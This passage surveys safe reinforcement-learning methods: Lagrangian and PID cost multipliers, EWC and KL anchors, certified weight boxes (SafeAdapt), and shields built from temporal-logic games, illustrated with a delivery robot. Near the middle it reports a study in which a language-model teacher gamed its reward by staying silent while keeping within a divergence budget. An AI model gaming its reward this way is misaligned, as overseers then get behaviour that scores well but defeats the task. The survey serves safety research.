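Δ is the present cost minus the limit, and I is the running sum of Δ. ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous update, or zero if the cost fell. The three K's set how strongly λ responds to each of these terms. For the robot, K_I = 100 reproduces the earlier update. Adding K_P = 2,000 raises λ by 2,000 × 0.01 = 20 as soon as the excess appears. λ then reaches 100 after 40 updates instead of 60, with 400 excess near misses instead of 600.

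With the ordinary update, Stooke and colleagues saw costs oscillate, or overshoot the limit and settle slowly, in most Safety Gym environments. The proportional term damped most of this, and the derivative term prevented overshoot in a test with a four-legged robot. A large step size also stopped the cost oscillation, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and the robot received less reward.

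### Current practice

In 2024, Wachi and colleagues described limits on expected total cost as one of the most popular formulations. Their table of methods lists no safety guarantee for constrained policy optimisation or PID control, either during or after training, presumably because the 2017 bound still allows violations. In 2026, Kushwaha and colleagues still treated constrained Markov decision processes as the prevailing framework. They called constrained policy optimisation a landmark, but added that it needs reliable cost estimates and more computation than ordinary training.

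Researchers continue to extend both families of methods. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on the 2017 algorithm. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents PID control and a newer controller, ADRC, as ways to make the multiplier more responsive. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) explains that ADRC estimates the combined disturbances acting on the cost and compensates for them. The ordinary update and PID control are special cases of ADRC. The researchers have tested ADRC Lagrangian methods only in simulation.

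These methods still need tuning. According to *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the widely used software library OmniSafe, a high starting value or step size for λ can lead to low reward, and a low one to violations. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, carried out 2,480 training runs on eight simulated tasks. They first trained policies with 25 fixed values of λ to map the best available trade-offs between reward and cost, then compared the ordinary update with PID control at two cost limits per task. Neither was consistently better, and the ranking depended on the limit. The method that performs best in a benchmark at one limit may therefore not be the best at the limit a site needs.

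### Average limits and strict limits

All these algorithms limit an average, but the managers may want a stricter limit. The table shows four versions of the limit over a run of 100 deliveries, with p = 0.02.

| Limit | Policy that meets it | Average reward | Expected near misses | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number at most 1 | Shortcut for half the deliveries | 11 | 1 | 63% |
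| Never more than 1 | Shortcut until the first near miss, then the long route | 10.87 | 0.87 | 87% |
| At most a 5% chance of any | Shortcut for about 2.5% of deliveries | 10.05 | 0.05 | 5% |
| None on any delivery | Long route always | 10 | 0 | 0% |

Never having more than one near miss lowers the robot's reward by only 0.13 per delivery compared with the average limit. But the robot must remember its near misses so far, and an ordinary policy for this task has no such memory. Wachi and colleagues show how to add it by tracking the remaining budget. The total stays within the limit exactly when no step's cost exceeds what is left. The robot doesn't need to know p for this, since at p = 0.05 it would only reach its first near miss sooner.

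A limit on the chance of any near miss ignores further near misses in a run after the first, so a robot that remembers the first would have no reason to avoid the shortcut for the rest of that run. Designers can also limit the average number of near misses over the worst runs, called the conditional value at risk. Under the average limit in the first row, the worst 5% of runs have about 3.4 near misses each. Kushwaha and colleagues note that such limits usually need specialised algorithms, because they don't fit the linear structure that makes the standard problem tractable.

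### Violations during learning

A method that ends within its cost limit can still do harm during training. Convergence proofs for multiplier methods have relied on λ changing more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that this can lead to many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) reports this pattern in its training runs. The controller at first followed the demand for power and broke its temperature constraints, then learned to meet them as the multipliers grew. It ended with fewer violations than controllers with fixed weights.

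Some ways of counting violations can hide this stage. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) distinguishes a soft count, which adds up cost minus limit over all runs, from a hard count, which leaves out runs that were under the limit. Suppose the robot follows its 60,000 deliveries on the shortcut with 60,000 on the long route. The soft count is then zero, because the shortcut's 600 near misses above the limit are offset by the long route's 600 below it, while the hard count is 600. A stricter standard requires every run during learning to stay within the limit.

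### Rare and underestimated costs

A multiplier can respond only to costs that the system measures. Suppose the managers limit injuries to one per 100,000 deliveries and the shortcut causes one per 50,000, twice the limit. In 98% of batches of 1,000 deliveries, the measured cost is zero and λ falls, so it rises only after somebody has been hurt.

Many systems also estimate future costs with a neural network, and those estimates tend to be too low. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 0.02, but the network estimates 0.01 for one and 0.03 for the other. An algorithm trying to reduce cost picks the action with the 0.01 estimate, and so underestimates the cost. The errors average zero, but choosing the lowest estimate favours errors that make an action look safe. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025)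 compared estimated costs with averages over 1,000 simulated runs and found consistent underestimation in both constrained policy optimisation and the PID method.

Their remedy records unsafe states the system has visited and adds an extra cost in similar states. In eight simulated tasks, it greatly reduced violations during training, with rewards similar to or better than those of the other methods. Adding a constant to every estimate did not work as well, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. But the remedy can only record dangers the system has already encountered.

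If the system's model does not include a danger, raising the multiplier λ does not help the system avoid it. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a minimal example for systems that train on the predictions of a learned model. A safe action has a reward of 0, and an unsafe one has a reward of 1 but a real cost of 1. The model has never recorded the harm, so it predicts zero cost for both. Real violations raise λ at every update, but the penalty, λ × 0, stays at zero for both actions, so the policy keeps choosing the unsafe one. A delivery robot whose model came from 20 lucky trips on the shortcut would have the same problem.

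*TraCeS* (2025) addresses cases where nobody records the cost of individual steps and a person only accepts or rejects a whole run, as a manager might after watching the robot for a shift. It learns from these labels which steps probably caused a rejection. In 12 simulated tasks, it learned policies that met the limit without seeing the true costs or the limit.

### Who bears the cost

A limit on average cost can be met even when one group bears all the risk. Suppose one delivery in ten happens during the cleaners' shift change, when the shortcut has a 10% chance of a near miss, and the path is empty at all other times. The robot can then take the shortcut for every delivery, because its average cost is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, exactly the limit. This averages ten near misses per 1,000 deliveries, all involving cleaners.

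Constrained Markov decision processes allow several costs, each with its own limit and multiplier. If the managers apply the 1% limit separately to the shift change, the robot can take the shortcut for only a tenth of the deliveries during that period. Near misses fall from ten per 1,000 deliveries to one, and the average reward drops only from 12 to 11.82. Someone still has to notice that the cleaners need their own limit. Only a tenth of the data is relevant to that limit, so its multiplier will be noisier or slower to adjust.

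A finer version uses a neural network to compute a separate multiplier for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this makes oscillation worse. Because the network generalises between similar states, it can also penalise safe states near dangerous ones. The paper proposes a more stable way to train the network.

### Limits that go out of date

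A multiplier adapts the penalty, but the limit and the definition of cost stay as the designer wrote them. The robot's managers might define a near miss as passing within one metre of a person. That could be a sensible measure of danger on a dry floor, but on ice the robot may need three metres to stop. It could then stay within its limit on near misses and still pass too close to people to stop in time.

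Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, keeps a high-level goal such as avoiding collisions fixed and lets the concrete constraints change with conditions. The system, LILAC+, has a detector that estimates the current context, such as traffic density, and a predictor that forecasts the context over the next H steps. It uses these estimates in three kinds of constraint.

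Context-based constraints change the safety thresholds themselves, such as the minimum gap to the car in front. Adaptation-speed constraints deal with the kind of lag that gave the robot 600 extra near misses. They compare how fast the context is likely to change with how fast the system can adapt:

ρ = v_req / v_cap

The required speed v_req is the predicted change in context divided by H. In the experiments, Tomashevskiy estimates the capacity v_cap from the largest recent change after which the system returned to permitted actions without using its fallback. When ρ is above 1, LILAC+ tightens its constraints in advance.

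Soft-to-hard constraints turn a total budget into a limit on each step:

τ = B / N

B is the unspent part of the budget and N is the number of steps left. The version in the experiments lowers τ further when the predicted risk is high or ρ is above 1. Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 10 near misses for 1,000 deliveries. At the start τ is 0.01, less than the shortcut's expected cost of 0.02, so the robot takes the long route. After 500 deliveries without a near miss, τ has risen to 10/500 = 0.02 and the robot can take the shortcut. The next near miss lowers τ to about 0.018, which rules out the shortcut for roughly 50 deliveries. This calculation uses expected costs, but Tomashevskiy's argument that the actual cost of a step stays below τ requires the system to predict costs exactly. The robot can't do that for the shortcut, because each trip costs either 0 or 1 and 0.02 is only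 the average.

If an action violates any of the three kinds of constraint, LILAC+ replaces it with a permitted one, much as a shield would. The constraints can also add penalties to the reward during training.

Tomashevskiy tested LILAC+ on a simulated car merging onto a motorway while traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise changed. The main comparison covers 30 runs under strong changes:

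| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed constraints had already removed 97% of the violations. LILAC+ removed about two-thirds of the rest but reduced the reward by a further 8%. The study did not compare LILAC+ with PID control or constrained policy optimisation, and Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the work needs stronger baselines and tests on other tasks.

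The more serious weakness is that the detector read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator. A real car would have to infer them from its sensors, and the experiment doesn't show how many violations wrong guesses would cause. Tomashevskiy's safety argument holds only if detection and prediction are accurate, changes are not too abrupt, and at least one safe action is available. The delivery robot could fail the first condition over a public holiday if its detector mistook the empty path for a lasting change. It would then relax its constraints just before everyone came back to work.

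## Limiting how far each update may change the system

A delivery robot that trained while the path was busy has learned to take the long route. If training continues after the path empties, the robot can learn to take the shortcut. It may then still take the shortcut when the crowds return, because of catastrophic forgetting. One way to preserve the safe behavior is to limit how far learning can move the network from a version known to be safe.

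Many algorithms already limit the size of a single update, including constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%, in one update. Small changes can still add up over many updates. A robot that takes the shortcut on 1% of deliveries and raises that share by a fifth at every update passes 50% after 22 updates. To limit the total drift, a designer has to measure it from a fixed version of the network, which serves as an anchor.

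### Elastic weight consolidation

The best-known anchor is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced as a remedy for forgetting. It adds a term to the loss on the new task:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ_i is a weight of the network and θ*_i is its value at the end of the old task. The designer chooses the strength λ, which is constant, unlike the self-adjusting multiplier written with the same symbol. The penalty pulls each weight back towards its old value like a spring, and F_i sets the spring's stiffness.

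F_i is the Fisher information, which measures how much the network's choices depend on weight i. To estimate it, engineers run the old policy, record N situations and the actions taken in them, and average a squared derivative:

F_i ≈ (1/N) Σ_n ( ∂ log π(a_n | s_n) / ∂θ_i )²

F_i measures how much a small change in a weight would alter the probabilities of the recorded actions. The larger F_i is, the more strongly the penalty holds the weight near its old value, and a weight with F_i near zero can move freely. The method relies on large networks having many different settings that perform equally well, so one that suits the new task probably lies close to the old one.

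The squared form comes from Bayes' rule. Up to a constant, the log-probability of the weights given the data from both tasks is

log p(new data | θ) + log p(θ | old data)

The log-probability of the new data is minus the loss on the new task. All the information about the weights from the old task is in p(θ | old data), which is too complicated to calculate. Kirkpatrick and colleagues replace it with a bell curve centred on θ*, whose width in each direction depends on F_i. The logarithm of a bell curve is a parabola, so the penalty contains a squared distance.

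The first tests of EWC used a series of image tasks, each with the same handwritten digits but with the pixels shuffled differently. Networks trained without a penalty forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally protected the old task but left too little freedom to learn the new one, while EWC allowed the network to learn the new task and retain the old one. On sets of ten Atari games, an agent without EWC never learned to play more than one game at a time. With EWC, the agent learned several, though it scored lower than ten separate networks would have.

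Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested whether F identifies the right weights by adding noise to a trained network only in directions that were irrelevant according to F. This should have done no harm, but it lowered the score as much as noise that followed the pattern of changes EWC allows. They concluded that the method underestimates the importance of some weights. This is a modest flaw when only a game score is at stake, but a rarely used safety behaviour may depend on a weight that EWC wrongly treats as unimportant.

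### How a strong reward overrides the springs

A penalty on drift competes with the reward, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. The delivery robot shows how abruptly this can happen. Suppose a single weight θ sets the probability of taking the shortcut:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

The safe version takes the shortcut on 1% of deliveries, which puts θ* at about −4.6. For a policy of this form F = q(1 − q), or 0.0099 at the safe version. Once the path has emptied, the robot trains on the plain reward, in which the shortcut is worth 2 more than the long route, with λ = 10. Learning stops where the pull of the reward equals the pull of the spring:

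2q(1 − q) = λF(θ − θ*)

The two sides balance at q = 1.3%, so the penalty holds the robot near its original behavior. If the shortcut's advantage rises from 2 to 5, they balance at q = 85%. The robot barely changes its behavior when the advantage is below about 3.8, but ends up taking the shortcut most of the time when it is above that. A larger λ raises this threshold, but for any fixed λ, a large enough reward will exceed it. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) gives this weakness as a reason to replace the penalties with a hard limit.

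At q = 50%, F would be 0.25, which is 25 times as large as in the example. The penalty for changing the policy is therefore weakest when the policy is nearly certain of its choice. This is a problem because a well-trained policy should be nearly certain of its choice near a serious hazard.

### The KL penalty

EWC measures drift in the weights. Designers can also measure drift in behaviour, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current policy π and a fixed reference policy π_ref:

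KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_a π(a) · log( π(a) / π_ref(a) )

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows when π often picks actions that are unlikely under π_ref. Training maximises the expected reward minus κ times the divergence, where κ sets the strength of the penalty. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, this penalty is common when training language models on human preferences. The reference is often the model before reinforcement learning, and the penalty makes the new model less likely to exploit errors in the learned reward.

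The best policy under this objective has a simple form. It multiplies each action's reference probability by e^(r/κ), where r is the action's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, writes this as a comparison between two options:

π(a)/π(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] · e^((r(a) − r(b))/κ)

Suppose the reference is the cautious robot, with odds of 1 to 99 of taking the shortcut. With κ = 1, a reward advantage of 2 for the shortcut multiplies those odds by e² = 7.4, so the robot takes it on 7% of deliveries. An advantage of 5 multiplies the odds by 148, and the robot takes the shortcut on 60% of deliveries. Because the odds grow exponentially with the reward gap, a moderate increase in reward can outweigh a strong preference in the reference.

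*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, notes that limiting divergence from a reference policy rules out an action only if the reference gives it a probability of exactly zero, because choosing it would then make the divergence infinite. A neural network with the usual softmax output gives every action some probability, however small, so designers who want to rule out an action have to block it explicitly.

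The penalty also limits only the size of a change, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that it does not control whether the policy changes for better or worse. If the robot had a third, perfectly safe route that the reference also chose 1% of the time, moving half of its deliveries there would incur the same penalty as moving them to the shortcut. According to the same paper, the penalty guarantees a low probability of cheating only if the reference rarely cheats and the permitted divergence is small.

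As a system keeps learning, its original version gradually becomes outdated as a reference, but replacing it with the latest version after each round loosens the overall limit on change. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that if each of k rounds runs to its optimum and the resulting policy becomes the next reference, the final policy is the same as after a single round with strength κ/k. With κ = 1 and an advantage of 2, the robot's use of the shortcut rises from 1% to 7%, 36%, 80% and 97% over four rounds, although every round applies the same penalty strength. In the paper's experiments on language models, resetting the reference led to a better true reward than lowering κ did, which the formula doesn't explain. Resets may therefore help training, but they remove the fixed reference for measuring drift.

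### Small divergence, large change in behaviour

Another difficulty is that the reference may only imitate the behaviour people trust. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied a reference that predicts what trusted humans would do. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor gives some probability to actions the humans would never take, because it has too little evidence to rule them out. A reward-seeking system can then choose those actions while staying close to the reference. They prove that, for an idealised predictor, some policies with nearly the highest possible reward stay close to the reference once something simple and unprecedented has happened. The bound on the divergence does not depend directly on how much human data the predictor has received.

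In one experiment, researchers trained a language model, Mixtral, to play a teacher whose reward depended on how positive a simulated student's replies sounded. A fixed penalty per token for diverging from the original model was "swamped and ignored" once the model found a rewarding strategy. A penalty strong enough to prevent that also stopped the model from learning anything. The researchers therefore capped the total divergence allowed in each conversation.

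With a divergence budget of 20 nats (units based on natural logarithms), the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so mutual silence reliably earned reward. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few silent turns. After that, the reference model predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less consistently. A second language model, acting as judge, preferred the untrained teacher in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat version and 89% with the 20-nat version.

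The experiment's analysis covered only six trained systems, and Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to test the theory fully. Still, it shows why a low average divergence is poor evidence of safety. One unusual action can change everything that follows, and in a longer conversation its divergence is averaged over more tokens. The robot could likewise follow its reference at every junction except the one where the shortcut begins.

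Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the human assigns to it. The system asks for help when these probabilities add up to too little. They prove that a system that stays close to this reference also stays close to the human's behavior, provided the true model of the human is among the plausible ones. Nobody has yet found a practical way to compute this reference.

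### Do robots forget safety?

Tests of EWC on games measure whether a system keeps its skills. Coursey and colleagues, at Vanderbilt University, built three simulated benchmarks to test whether robots also stay within safety limits when conditions change. In two of them, a two-legged "half-cheetah" and a four-legged "ant" run under a speed limit while losing and regaining legs every million steps. In the third, a robot arm with a mug of coffee in its way closes a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats the sequence. To measure safety violations, the researchers counted the steps above the speed limit or, for the arm, used the tilt of the mug in degrees.

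The experiments compared eight algorithms, with five random seeds each. The main proposed method, Safe EWC, combines PPO, EWC's penalty on weight changes and the penalised reward r − 5C. The table shows averages for five of the eight algorithms. Forgetting is the drop in performance when a robot returns to an earlier task, as a share of the performance it had gained on that task.

| Method | Half-cheetah: cost | Half-cheetah: forgetting | Ant: cost | Ant: forgetting | Arm: success | Arm: cost | Arm: forgetting |
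|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7,368 | 0.24 | 9,181 | 0.02 | 89% | 112,210 | 0.44 |
| PPO with EWC | 6,423 | 0.24 | 11,062 | 0.01 | 88% | 130,253 | 0.37 |
| CPO | 496 | 0.59 | 886 | 0.30 | 85% | 68,818 | 0.56 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 577 | 0.24 | 801 | 0.01 | 1% | 18,057 | −0.62 |
| Safe EWC | 393 | 0.18 | 312 | 0.05 | 14% | 25,014 | 0.07 |

EWC on its own did little for safety. On the ant and the arm, the average cost was higher with EWC than without it. EWC preserves what the old policy did, so it keeps a system safe only if that policy was safe, and a policy that learned from reward alone was already breaking the speed limit.

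CPO kept costs fairly low on the two running robots but forgot more than any other method on the half-cheetah. On the arm, its cost jumped when the task changed from the tap to the button, and again when the button task returned, although the rule about the mug had stayed the same. Safe EWC avoided these jumps but completed only 14% of its tasks, including 39% on the button and almost none on the tap or the drawer.

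The penalty weight may explain much of that failure. With a weight of 5, the half-cheetah loses 5 points for each step above the speed limit. A mug lying on its side has a cost of 90, so the arm loses 450 points for each step the mug stays there. The arm probably learned to stay away from the mug, which stood between it and its goal. Its low forgetting score is therefore not much of a success, because it had learned almost nothing that it could forget. The PID method has the same problem, with a success rate of 1%.

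Large differences between runs make some of the rankings uncertain. On the half-cheetah, the average cost (± standard deviation) is 393 ± 452 for Safe EWC and 496 ± 110 for CPO, so the gap of about 100 could easily be chance. The difference is much clearer on the ant, at 312 ± 66 against 886 ± 86. For the arm, PPO's standard deviation is more than twice its average cost.

The benchmarks also differ in whether safety and memory conflict. With CPO, they conflict on all three. But the PID method was far safer than PPO on the half-cheetah and forgot no more, and most methods forgot very little on the ant. Coursey and colleagues explain that most of the ant policies were still improving late in the sequence, so training on one body helped with the next. CPO had learned faster, so it had more performance to lose.

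Two of their further experiments help show what worked. In one, they weakened the springs on weights associated with costly behaviour, so that the robot could forget what was unsafe and keep the rest. Costs stayed close to those of ordinary EWC. In the other, they moved the cost penalty from the reward to the loss, and the cost on the half-cheetah rose from 393 to 6,423. They suggest that other terms in the loss outweighed the penalty. But every figure reported for this version is identical to the figure for EWC with no penalty, so it's more likely that the measured cost entered the loss as a number that didn't depend on the weights, and had no effect on learning. In reinforcement learning, a penalty must affect how the algorithm rates actions, not just the total loss it reports.

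The study did not test PPO with the penalised reward but without EWC, so we can't tell how much of Safe EWC's success comes from EWC. It also gave the algorithms the start of each task. EWC needs this because it has to save the old weights and estimate F before the weights start to change. In their Atari work, Kirkpatrick and colleagues let the agent infer which game it was playing, and giving it the correct game improved the score only modestly. But Atari games look very different from one another, whereas a path that gradually empties has no obvious moment at which to save the cautious robot's weights.

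### Adapting a real robot arm

In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried a similar combination on a KUKA industrial arm. They first trained it in a simulator that varied sensor noise and joint stiffness widely, so that it learned a cautious general policy. They then let the real arm continue learning, using EWC to penalize changes to the parameters most important to that policy.

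Their learning algorithm also controls the direction of each update. When the cost is well below its limit, the update follows only the reward. When the cost is clearly too high, the update only reduces cost. In between, the algorithm combines the two directions after removing from each any part that works against the other. For example, if the reward direction for two weights is (2, −1) and the cost-reducing direction is (0, 1), the −1 would undo some of the cost reduction, so the reward's contribution becomes (2, 0).

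They compared the unchanged policy with four adapted versions on a task of reaching for four targets. The versions were adapted for reward alone or for both reward and safety, each with and without springs. Adapting for reward alone made the arm speed up, overshoot and hit its safety limits, even with springs. This supports the Vanderbilt finding that an anchor does not replace a safety objective. With both objectives but no springs, the arm adapted quickly to the current target but did worse on the others. Only the version with both objectives and springs improved on the unchanged policy across all the targets.

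On a harder task, the arm had to grasp a box without hitting its stand. Adaptation raised the success rate on the real arm from 20% to 60% and removed the collisions that the unchanged policy had caused. All the success rates are multiples of 20% over five seeds, so each may come from as few as five attempts. The result shows that the approach can work on hardware, but doesn't reliably estimate the benefit.

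The springs also slowed the arm's learning when its general policy was a poor fit for the real system, so it took longer to become safe. An anchor can therefore prolong unsafe behaviour. A delivery robot whose saved version comes from a quiet month would be slow to give up the shortcut when the crowds came back. Josifovski and colleagues also assume that real conditions stay within the range the simulator covered, and their system can't detect when conditions fall outside it.

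### SafeAdapt: a box of safe weights

Anisimov and colleagues developed SafeAdapt, a method that sets a boundary no update can cross. It starts from a policy that is safe on an old task and prepares the boundary before learning on the new task begins. Other methods train freely and then test whether to accept the finished update.

The first step is to list the unsafe pairs of situation and action. A pair is unsafe if the action has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state. Engineers can do this without a full model of the environment, often by writing a general rule such as "next to a hole, moving towards it is unsafe". Every situation on the list must also have at least one safe action.

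SafeAdapt then looks for a box around the old weights:

θ*_i − α_i ≤ θ_i ≤ θ*_i + α_i for every weight i

It makes the widths α_i as large as it can while every policy in the box still chooses a safe action in every listed situation. There are infinitely many such policies, so it can't test them one by one. Instead, it uses interval bound propagation, which passes ranges through the network rather than single numbers. From the lowest and highest value of each weight, it calculates bounds on each action's score, and from these the lowest total probability that the safe actions could have.

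The remaining question is how high that probability must be. With k safe actions, the answer is above k/(1 + k), and the proof takes two lines:

1. If the k safe actions have a total probability above k/(1 + k), their average is above 1/(1 + k), so at least one of them has a probability above 1/(1 + k).
2. The unsafe actions share what is left, which is less than 1/(1 + k), so none of them can match that safe action, and the most likely action is safe.

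The threshold is 1/2 with one safe action and 3/4 with three. The top choice can be safe even when the total probability of the safe actions is below the threshold. For example, if one safe action has a probability of 0.25 and four unsafe ones have 0.1875 each, the top choice is safe although the total is below 1/2. Below the threshold, the top choice can also become unsafe as the total rises. Suppose two safe actions have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, and an unsafe one has 0.40. If these change to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the safe total rises from 0.60 to 0.61, but the unsafe action becomes the top choice.

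Once SafeAdapt's box is set, an ordinary algorithm learns the new task. After each update, any weight that has left the box is moved back to the nearest edge. For the one-weight robot, the box runs from about −9.2 to just below 0. At 0, the robot would be equally likely to take the shortcut or the long route. An advantage of 5 was enough to overcome the EWC penalty, but here even an advantage of 5,000 would leave the weight inside the box after each update.

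Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on Frozen Lake, a small grid on which an agent must reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. The holes were in different places in the old and new tasks. The table shows averages over ten seeds on a 4-by-4 grid.

| Training on the new task | Old task: hazardous situations handled safely | Old task: safe trajectories | Old task: reward | New task: reward |
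|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free updating | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| EWC | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Judging by the spread between seeds, each trained agent was either always safe or never safe on the old task, so free updating preserved safety in one run out of ten, and EWC in only six, even with a penalty weight (λ) of 5,000. After free updating, the agent still acted safely in 88% of the hazardous situations but almost always fell into a hazard, because the few situations it got wrong were on its usual path. A test that samples situations at random could make such an agent look much safer than it is.

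On an 8-by-8 grid, SafeAdapt kept every trajectory on the old task safe, compared with 12% for EWC and none for free updating. Its success on the new task fell to 88%, while the other two still reached 100%. In a second game, where an agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones, every method produced safe trajectories on the old task, so SafeAdapt's advantage appeared only in situations that the agents didn't reach. The box protects safety but doesn't stop the agent from getting worse at the old task, where its reward fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as after free updating.

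### Limits of the certificate

The guarantee requires a finite list of situations and actions. A grid with 64 squares meets this requirement, but a robot with a camera can see practically endless different images. Anisimov and colleagues leave continuous environments to future work. The ranges also widen as they pass through the layers of a network, so the certified box for a larger network may be too small for useful learning. Even on a small grid, the box may not contain a policy that does well on the new task.

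The certificate also assumes that the agent always takes its most likely action. The delivery robot at the edge of its box slightly prefers the long route, so under this assumption it never takes the shortcut. If it instead picks actions at random according to their probabilities, it takes the shortcut on almost half of its deliveries. Learning algorithms such as PPO pick actions this way during training to explore, so the certificate covers how the agent would behave on the old task if training stopped at any given point, but not the actions it tries during training.

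The definition of an unsafe action may also be stricter than the managers want. Like the strictest hard constraints, it covers any action that might cause harm, so the robot could never take the shortcut, even on the few deliveries where the managers would accept it.

Finally, the box covers only the hazards of the old task. On Frozen Lake, the box keeps an agent that returns to the old grid away from the old holes, but the agent can fall into the new holes while it learns where they are. A delivery robot certified for the footpath would have no protection at a loading bay that opened the following month. Engineers would have to list the new hazards, train a policy that avoids both the new and old ones, and certify a new box around that policy.

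## Shields that block unsafe actions

A shield checks each action before the system carries it out and blocks those that could break a rule. The network can still learn anything, whereas a certified box limits what it can learn. On the work site, a shield could block the shortcut whenever somebody is near the path, however strongly the robot's policy favours it.

Engineers calculate a shield from a formal specification, which states what must never happen, and a model of how the environment can behave. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) brought the idea to reinforcement learning from earlier work on conventional control systems. They wanted every run to satisfy the specification, both in training and in use. They also wanted the shield to interfere as little as possible, blocking an action only if it could lead to a violation.

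### Writing the specification

Shield specifications usually use linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". "Always" (G) means that a statement holds at every step, "next" (X) that it holds at the following step, and "eventually" (F) that it holds now or at some later step.

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. The pump must run when the water is high, but it must stay off when methane is present because it could cause an explosion. The controller has to keep two guarantees, and it relies on two assumptions about the mine:

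| Part | Formula in words |
|---|---|
| Guarantee 1 | Always (if high water, then next pump on) |
| Guarantee 2 | Always (if methane, then next pump off) |
| Assumption 1 | Always (if the pump is on now and was on one step ago, then next no high water) |
| Assumption 2 | Always (no high water or no methane) |

The second assumption rules out high water and methane at the same time. Georgescu and colleagues include it for simplicity.

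Both guarantees are safety properties, so a finite record can show a violation. A goal such as "the water eventually falls" is a liveness property, and no finite record can disprove it, because the water might still fall later. Georgescu and colleagues also considered a version with the goal that high water always clears eventually. No controller could guarantee this under the original assumptions, since methane might never leave and the pump could then never run. They had to assume in addition that methane repeatedly disappears for at least two steps at a time. A monitor can't detect a breach of that assumption either, but it can warn engineers when methane has lasted unusually long.

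### Solving the game

Engineers calculate the shield by treating the system and its environment as opponents in a game. In each round of the mine-pump game, the environment chooses the water and methane levels, and then the system sets the pump. The system loses if it breaks a guarantee. The solver computes the winning region, the set of states from which the system can avoid ever losing, whatever the environment does within the assumptions.

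The standard method works backwards:

1. Start with every state in which no guarantee is already broken.
2. Remove each state in which the environment has a move that leaves the system with no action leading to a remaining state.
3. Repeat the second step until no more states drop out.
4. In each remaining state, allow only the actions that are certain to lead to another remaining state.

In the mine, the system loses if high water and methane occur together, because the pump would next have to be both on and off. Assumption 2 prevents the environment from entering such a state, and the system can win from any other. The shield forces the pump on when the water is high and off when methane is present. Otherwise, it lets the learning agent choose, and the agent might pump early while electricity is cheap.

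Without assumption 2, the environment can release methane, which forces the pump off, and then raise the water while the methane remains. It can do this from any state, so the winning region is empty and no shield exists.

Alshiekh and colleagues use a water tank to show how a shield can block an action seconds before it could cause harm. The tank holds 100 litres, and up to 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres while nothing flows out.

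The game for this tank has only 602 states, although the real water level varies continuously. The model can be this coarse because it covers only what matters for safety and leaves out the heater's energy use, which the agent has to learn. But the proof applies only if the model includes everything the real tank can do.

### Masking and replacing actions

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer et al., 2024) distinguishes two ways of connecting a shield to a learner. In pre-shielding, the shield masks unsafe actions, so the agent chooses only from the rest. In post-shielding, the agent chooses freely and the shield replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. Pre-shielding requires a learning algorithm that accepts a changing list of actions, while post-shielding also works with a finished policy that was not designed for a shield.

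*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates masking with current software. The program calculates the risk of every action in every state of a model and passes the learner a mask. In one task, an agent had to avoid slipping into lava. With risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agent earned high rewards early in training and had few violations. An unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it had violations throughout training.

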